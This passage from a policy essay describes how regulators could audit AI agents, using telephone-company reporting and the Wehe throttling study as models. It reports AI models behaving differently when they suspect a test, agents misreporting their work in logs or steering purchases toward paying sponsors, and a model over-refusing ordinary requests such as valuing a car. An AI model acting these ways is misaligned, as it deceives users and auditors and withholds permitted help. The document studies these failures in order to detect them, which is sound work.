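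The timing of a refusal matters more for an agent than it did for a telegraph company, because an agent can stop partway through a task. A customer whose telegram was refused still had the message and could try to send it another way, but a user whose agent cancels one insurance policy and stops before buying its replacement is left uninsured. The rule should therefore require an agent that stops to tell the user immediately what it has and hasn't done. If the provider closes an account, the user would also need time to retrieve messages and move passwords elsewhere. Appeals would need to be quick, since a user whose insurance is about to expire can't wait a month for a decision.

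## How compliance could be audited

In the car insurance example, neither the user nor the losing insurers can tell whether the agent chose a policy because of a commission, so an auditor has to check. The auditor needs something to measure, enough access to measure it, and a rule for how large a difference counts as a breach. Regulators and researchers have worked out ways to do this for telephone and internet companies.

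### What telephone companies had to report

A 1996 law opened the long-distance market to the Bell companies, which ran most local telephone networks. Competing long-distance companies still needed the Bell companies' lines to reach customers. A Bell company could therefore help its own long-distance business by connecting or repairing its rivals' lines slowly, much as a model provider could help its own agent by answering rival agents slowly.

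Congress required each Bell company to run its long-distance business through a separate affiliate and to have an independent auditor check the arrangement every two years, with the results made public. According to the FCC's *Section 272(d) Biennial Audit of Verizon Communications, Inc* (2003), Verizon wanted to keep confidential how many dedicated lines its own affiliates and other companies had bought from it, since the figures might help competitors. The FCC refused because the law required publication and outsiders needed to read the results to comment usefully on them.

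In 2007 the FCC stopped requiring the Bell companies to use separate affiliates, which had forced them to employ duplicate officers and staff. It still assumed that the companies could use their local lines to raise rivals' costs (Federal Register, 2007). It therefore made them report how they handled orders, installations and repairs, so that anyone could compare the service a company gave itself with the service it gave competitors. The FCC (2019) later ended the rule that competitors' orders must not take longer than the company's own. A draft of that decision also proposed ending the reports, according to Kelley Drye's *FCC Considering Partial Grant of Regulatory Forbearance for Incumbent Carriers*.

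The comparison was a good test because the standard was how the company treated itself. A company can't easily argue that a repair takes ten days if repairs for its own affiliate take two. The figures also didn't include what customers said on the telephone, but they came from the company's own records, which was a weakness.

For customer data, telephone companies make a yearly declaration instead. The FCC's *Telecommunications Carriers and Interconnected VoIP Providers Must File Annual Reports Certifying Compliance* (2026) explains what the declaration must contain. An officer of the company must sign a statement that they personally know its procedures are adequate. The company must also explain how those procedures work and summarise the past year's complaints about unauthorised disclosure. Small companies have to file too. Fines for a violation can reach $251,322 a day, up to a maximum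 of about $2.5 million, and a false statement can lead to prison.

This makes a named person responsible, but a company with adequate procedures on paper can still leak customer records. The FCC also found that some companies said they had procedures without explaining them. Another requirement in the same rules would be more useful for AI agents. Telephone companies must record every disclosure of customer records to another company and keep that record for at least a year. An agent provider could similarly record which companies received part of a user's mail, and for which errand.

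### How Wehe caught mobile networks

Wehe is a phone app that tests whether an internet provider slows down particular services. It needs no help from the provider. It works as follows:

1. The researchers record the data that an app such as YouTube exchanges while it plays a video.
2. The user's phone replays the recording to and from Wehe's own server, so the network sees what looks like YouTube.
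3. The phone also replays a version with every bit reversed. The amount and timing of the data stay the same, but the network's equipment no longer recognises it as YouTube.
4. Wehe compares the speeds. It reports a difference to the user only if the gap is statistically significant, is at least 10%, and appears again in a second pair of replays.

The repetition is there to rule out noise from bad network conditions, as M-Lab, which publishes Wehe's data, explains.

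*A Large-Scale Analysis of Deployed Traffic Differentiation Practices* (Li, Akhavan Niaki and colleagues, 2019) analysed 1,045,413 tests by 126,249 users over about a year. Of the 144 internet providers with enough tests, 30 slowed or blocked at least one service. *You're Not Imagining Online Video Throttling on Your Phone* (Kharif, 2019) reports the American results. AT&T slowed Netflix in 70% of tests and YouTube in 74%, but never slowed Amazon's Prime Video. T-Mobile slowed Prime Video in about 51%.

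The tests also undermined the companies' explanations. Mobile companies said they slowed video to relieve congestion, but Li and colleagues found no sign that they did so more often at busy times of day. After a Sprint spokesperson said the company did not single out any content provider, the researchers bought a Sprint SIM card and found that the company did.

Pooling results across customers mattered as much as pairing the tests. Only 4.8% of YouTube tests on Sprint showed the slowdown, perhaps because it affected only certain data plans, so a single customer would probably have missed it or blamed a bad signal.

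Wehe had no access to users' plans, so it could not identify people who had agreed to slower video for a lower price. Its recordings also went out of date when a service changed how it sent video. And it could not detect throttling based on destination, because all the test traffic went to Wehe's server. All these problems are harder with agents. Still, the researchers had many tests from France, where throttling was illegal, and found no throttling by mobile companies there, so such a rule can be both checked and obeyed.

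### Testing whether a commission changes the choice

A paired test of an agent could vary only which insurer, if any, pays the agent's provider. Suppose an auditor creates two imitation insurers that offer the same cover at the same price, and the provider supplies a test copy of its agent with its real instructions. In one set of runs, neither insurer pays the provider. In the other, the first insurer pays it $60 for each sale.

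Agents don't always give the same answer to the same request, so a single pair of runs proves little. Suppose the agent picks the first insurer 50% of the time when nobody pays and 55% of the time when that insurer does. The auditor must choose two error rates before working out how many runs would reveal this difference. A significance level of 5% means that a fair agent would fail the test one time in twenty. Power of 80% means that the test would catch a real rise of this size four times in five. The usual formula for the number of runs in each arm is:

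n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance and power, and p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 0.50 and 0.55. This gives about 7.85 × 0.4975 ÷ 0.0025, or roughly 1,560 runs per arm and 3,120 in total. Smaller effects need far more runs:

| Rise in how often the agent picks the sponsor | Runs needed per arm |
|---|---|
| From 50% to 70% | 90 |
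| From 50% to 60% | 385 |
| From 50% to 55% | 1,560 |
| From 50% to 51% | 39,200 |

An audit of a hundred or so runs would detect effects as large as those in the flight-booking experiments. A careful provider might steer much less. If an agent renewed a million policies a year, raising the sponsor's share by five percentage points would still move 50,000 customers to the sponsor. If the sponsor charged each of them $60 more, those customers would lose $3 million in total.

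An auditor who tests 20 insurers at the 5% level should expect one false alarm even if the agent is fair. Testing each insurer at the 0.25% level keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, but raises the requirement to about 2,970 runs per arm. The runs must also be independent. If the agent remembers earlier errands, 1,000 runs from one account may be little more than one decision repeated, so each run should start from a fresh account or an erased memory.

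A statistically significant difference should not by itself count as a breach, because with enough runs even a trivial difference becomes significant. The law could set a minimum effect size, as Wehe does, and require the provider to explain anything larger, since the provider would know whether an innocent difference between the arms caused it.

Personalisation is easier to control for in a test than in real sales. Both arms of the test use the same invented person, with the same mailbox and preferences, so the customer's wishes can't explain a difference between the arms. The auditor should repeat the test with several invented people, since an agent may steer wealthy users more than poor ones.

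If the model is updated after the auditor finishes one arm but before the other begins, the update could create a false difference between them. Alternating runs between the arms spreads the effect of any update evenly. A provider should also have to repeat the test after each major update. The runs are automatic and can stop at the approval screen, so the test doesn't require buying 3,120 insurance policies.

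An auditor can test for a preference trained into the model by swapping two real insurers' names between the offers. Changing the commission will not reveal this kind of preference. If the agent chooses the same insurer whichever offer carries its name, it has a preference. There may be a good reason for it, such as that insurer's record of paying claims. Comparing the agent with others whose providers have no deal with the insurer would help to separate reputation from favouritism.

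### Equal speed and honest routing

Besanson and Celani propose an equal-quality duty for model providers. The parity tests that would check it closely resemble the telephone companies' reports. The measurements include response times, error rates and how often the provider rejects requests for exceeding a limit.

Averages can hide poor service, so the test also covers the slowest responses. Suppose 95% of requests finish within 2 seconds for the provider's own agent and within 2.4 seconds for a start-up's agent, a gap of 20%. Besanson and Celani suggest investigating gaps of more than 15% that persist over a rolling seven-day window, unless the provider has documented an objective reason. Penalties would depend on the provider's revenue from running models.

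If the threshold is fixed, a provider knows how much it can discriminate without triggering an investigation. It could keep the gap at 14% indefinitely, which might be enough to make a rival's agent seem slow. A regulator could also investigate smaller gaps that always favour the provider. A start-up can time its own requests, but only the provider has comparable figures for the provider's agent, so an auditor would need the provider's raw records and would have to send test requests to check them.

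The routing logs in the same proposal would record the agent's choices among tools and sellers, but not the model's private reasoning. In the insurance errand, if the log showed that the agent considered only three of the five insurers, an auditor would naturally ask why it left out the other two.

The log's weakest entry is the one on whether a commercial relationship influenced the choice, because software can record a rule that moved a paying insurer up the list but not a preference that nobody wrote down as a rule. An auditor should therefore compare the logs with the results of paired tests.

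### Scripted tests of loyalty

*Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) instead writes the duties into a contract and checks whether an agent's answers follow it. The contract covers loyalty, care, obedience and disclosure, and a separate file sets the user's limits, such as $200 per purchase and a list of approved shops. Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative commissioned the work.

The tests consist of 47 tasks, 40 for consumers and seven for businesses. In April 2026 Greenwood gave them to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that was already old, with the duties and limits in its instructions. Seven scoring programs checked for specific behaviour, such as asking for confirmation before a purchase. A second model, GPT-4o, then judged whether each answer matched a description of what a loyal agent would do.

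The model passed all seven business tasks and 33 of the 40 consumer tasks. In each of the seven it failed, it refused to do something it should have done. When asked what a 2018 Honda Civic was worth, it replied that it was only authorised to carry out transactions with certain sellers. It also declined to recommend a restaurant. An agent with strict instructions to be loyal may become too cautious to be useful and still get a perfect score on a test that counts only betrayals.

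The results provide less evidence about steering, because only three of the 47 tasks presented the model with a commission or similar conflict. It passed all three, but an agent that steered half the time would also pass all three one time in eight. In one of these tasks, the model listed televisions without explicitly mentioning affiliate links and still passed the conflict test. Determining whether a commission affected the list requires comparing it with answers written when no seller was paying.

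The perfect score for confirmation also needs careful interpretation because it includes answers in which the model refused to help and so had no purchase to confirm. The tests examine only text, so they can't show whether a real agent would wait for the user's reply before paying.

Greenwood discloses most of the limits. He did not measure how much the judge's scores vary between runs, could not fix the exact model versions, and says the results do not certify any agent as loyal. He also corrected an earlier version that passed answers on conflict when there was no conflict to test. A company's "100% pass rate" could easily contain the same mistake, so an audit should report how many tasks actually tested each duty.

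Scripted tests work best for clear promises, such as never spending more than $200 without asking. They take few resources to run, anyone can repeat them, and the contract defines in advance what counts as a breach.

### Leaks, altered messages and refusals

To test confidentiality, an auditor can plant markers, which are invented details that exist nowhere else. The auditor fills a test mailbox with realistic messages that include a new email address, a new telephone number, and an accident that never happened. If an advertiser writes to the address, or another user's agent mentions the accident, the information has leaked. Companies that rent out mailing lists have long planted false names in them to catch customers who copy the lists.

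Each recipient must get a different marker. An agent has to give an insurer some contact details to get a quote, and the insurer might then sell them. If each of the five insurers receives a different email address for the test user, the auditor can tell which insurer leaked the address and will not blame the agent provider. The auditor can also play the sister by writing to the test user from another invented account and checking whether anyone uses her message for something else.

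A marker planted in an email, such as a mention of an accident, reveals a leak only if it reaches somebody the auditor can observe. A provider could add the accident to an advertising profile without sending it to anyone. The auditor may be able to detect this with a paired test, which compares the advertisements that follow from two sets of mailboxes, identical except that one mentions a new baby. Training on emails is harder to detect because a model may learn from an email without repeating it, so the auditor would have to inspect the provider's records of what went into the training data. If the provider uses confidential computing, outside checks of the published software would give more assurance than any number of markers.

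Non-interference is the easiest duty to test from outside, because the auditor can control both the sender and the recipient. A test user dictates a complaint about a mishandled claim and tells the agent to send it word for word. The auditor owns the receiving address and compares the text and time of arrival with what was sent and when. Any change or delay that the agent didn't mention is a breach. When the user asks the agent to write the complaint, the auditor can only check for essentials, such as whether it mentions the mishandled claim.

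An auditor could also test for unfair refusals by sending the same lawful request from many accounts and changing one detail, such as whether a complaint is about an insurer or the agent provider itself. A higher refusal rate for complaints about the provider would be hard to defend as a safety measure. The provider's records could show how many accounts it closed, under which published rule, and how long appeals took. These figures would not show whether each decision was fair, so the auditor would also need to read a random sample of the cases.

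### Agents that recognise a test

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during those tests. An agent provider could do something similar, for example by turning off commissions for accounts that look like an auditor's.

An AI model may also behave differently in tests even if nobody intended it to. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model sometimes wrote that it thought it was being tested. A model could easily recognize a test from details such as a mailbox with only twelve tidy emails and two unfamiliar insurers.

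Auditors can remove some of the clues that a test is under way by giving their invented users years of untidy mail, sending them to real websites, and spreading the runs over weeks. Providers' terms may prohibit false accounts, so a law would need to protect approved auditors from lawsuits and account closures. The law should not require auditors to tell the provider in advance which accounts are theirs.

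Evidence from real users is a useful check on the tests. Li and colleagues compared their volunteers' results with experiments on SIM cards they had bought themselves, and the two agreed. An auditor of agents could ask volunteers what their agents bought, then compare the sponsor's share of those purchases with its share in the tests. A much higher share among real users would justify a closer look, though it would not prove cheating, because their circumstances differ from those in the tests. But volunteers are rarely typical. Over 60% of Wehe's tests came from the United States, and its users tended to have expensive phones.

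### Records for users, and auditors for hire

The draft AI AGENT Act would give users a record of their agent's actions. That record could reveal steering only if it listed the main options the agent found, their prices, the option it chose and any payment to the agent's provider.

The model should not write this record, because a model that misreports its work to the user may misreport it in the log too. The surrounding software can record each search, message and payment as it happens. The user can check some entries against independent evidence, such as the old insurer's confirmation that it received the cancellation letter, but missing entries are harder to notice.

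Most users will never read these records, but if the records can be downloaded in a standard format, users could share them with a consumer group, which could look for patterns across thousands of purchases. Wehe similarly pooled its users' tests to detect throttling by internet providers.

Independent certification would spare users the effort, but certifiers have a conflict of interest if the industry they examine pays them, as the draft act would allow. The telephone audits had the same weakness because, according to the FCC, the law required each company to "obtain and pay for" its own audit.

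Publishing the audits partly guarded against lenient auditors. After the 2003 decision about Verizon, anyone had 60 days to comment on the full report, so rivals who knew how long their own orders had taken could challenge findings that were too lenient. Audits of AI agents should be public for the same reason.

Changing how auditors are paid may work better still. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues tested this with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, by assigning them to factories at random, paying them from a central pool and rechecking some of their readings. These auditors were much less likely than others to falsely report that a factory met the limits. The FTC could similarly collect a fee from every agent provider and choose the auditors itself, though that would give it still more influence over which agents reach the market.

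### Complete logs and private mail

An auditor checking for disloyalty would want a complete log of what the agent read, considered and did. That log would include private messages, such as an email from the user's sister, and police and litigants look for records of this kind. Providers therefore have a reason to delete the log under their duty of confidentiality, even though keeping it would help show whether they met their duty of loyalty.

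*Private Again* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) examines a similar conflict. It describes agents that shop anonymously, using single-use payment cards and parcel lockers, so the seller never learns who the customer is and therefore can't charge anyone more because of their race or neighbourhood. But if anyone does suffer discrimination, there will be no evidence to prove it, because nobody can compare how the seller treated different groups. One solution it considers is for agent providers to keep audit trails "releasable only upon judicial authorization".

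This is sensible for finding out who was behind a fraud, but it would do little to expose steering. Mukherjee and Chang point out that American courts expect people to state specific facts when they sue, though those facts may become available only during the lawsuit. A user who has never heard of the $1,150 policy has no such facts to state. A court order is also weaker protection than it sounds, since judges signed thousands of location-data warrants that Google considered too broad.

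A better arrangement would treat parts of the log differently. The provider could keep a short record of each purchase, with the options, prices, commissions and result, which an approved auditor could sample without a court order. The contents of messages would stay on the user's device, or in storage that only the user could unlock. Linking a purchase to a person's name would require a court order. This wouldn't fully protect privacy, because even a short record can reveal sensitive information, such as the purchase of a pregnancy test.

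Paired tests avoid much of the conflict because the mailboxes they use belong to no real person. If every user has a right to a complete record of their own agent's actions, an auditor with test accounts has that right too, and can study the test accounts' logs without the provider keeping everyone else's mail. Wehe protected its users in a similar way, by replaying the researchers' own recordings and never looking at what users watched.

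### A test for each duty

Some of these tests need only an ordinary account, while others depend on records that the company would have to hand over.

| Duty | Test | Access needed | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model providers treat rival agents equally | Compare speed, errors and refused requests with those of the provider's own agent | The provider's service records, plus test requests | Small gaps below the threshold, and models trained to suit the provider's own tools |
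| Agents choose sellers without favour | Change which seller pays, or swap sellers' names, and compare choices; check routing logs | A test copy of the agent and the list of commercial deals | Agents that recognise the test |
| Agents are loyal to the user's instructions and limits | Scripted tasks, and records of options and payments | An ordinary account and the user's own records | Few tasks involve real conflicts, and records may omit options |
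| Providers keep messages confidential | Planted markers, matched mailboxes and yearly certificates | Test mailboxes, plus records of disclosures and training data | Silent use inside the company |
| Agents deliver messages unaltered | Send exact text to an address the auditor controls | Ordinary accounts at both ends | Letters that the user asked the agent to write |
| Providers serve users on equal terms | Send matched lawful requests and sample refusals and appeals | Ordinary accounts and the provider's refusal records | Vague rules that can justify almost any refusal |
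| Platforms admit users' agents | Compare outside agents' access with that of the platform's own agent | The platform's interface records and reasons for refusal | Security reasons that outsiders can't easily check |
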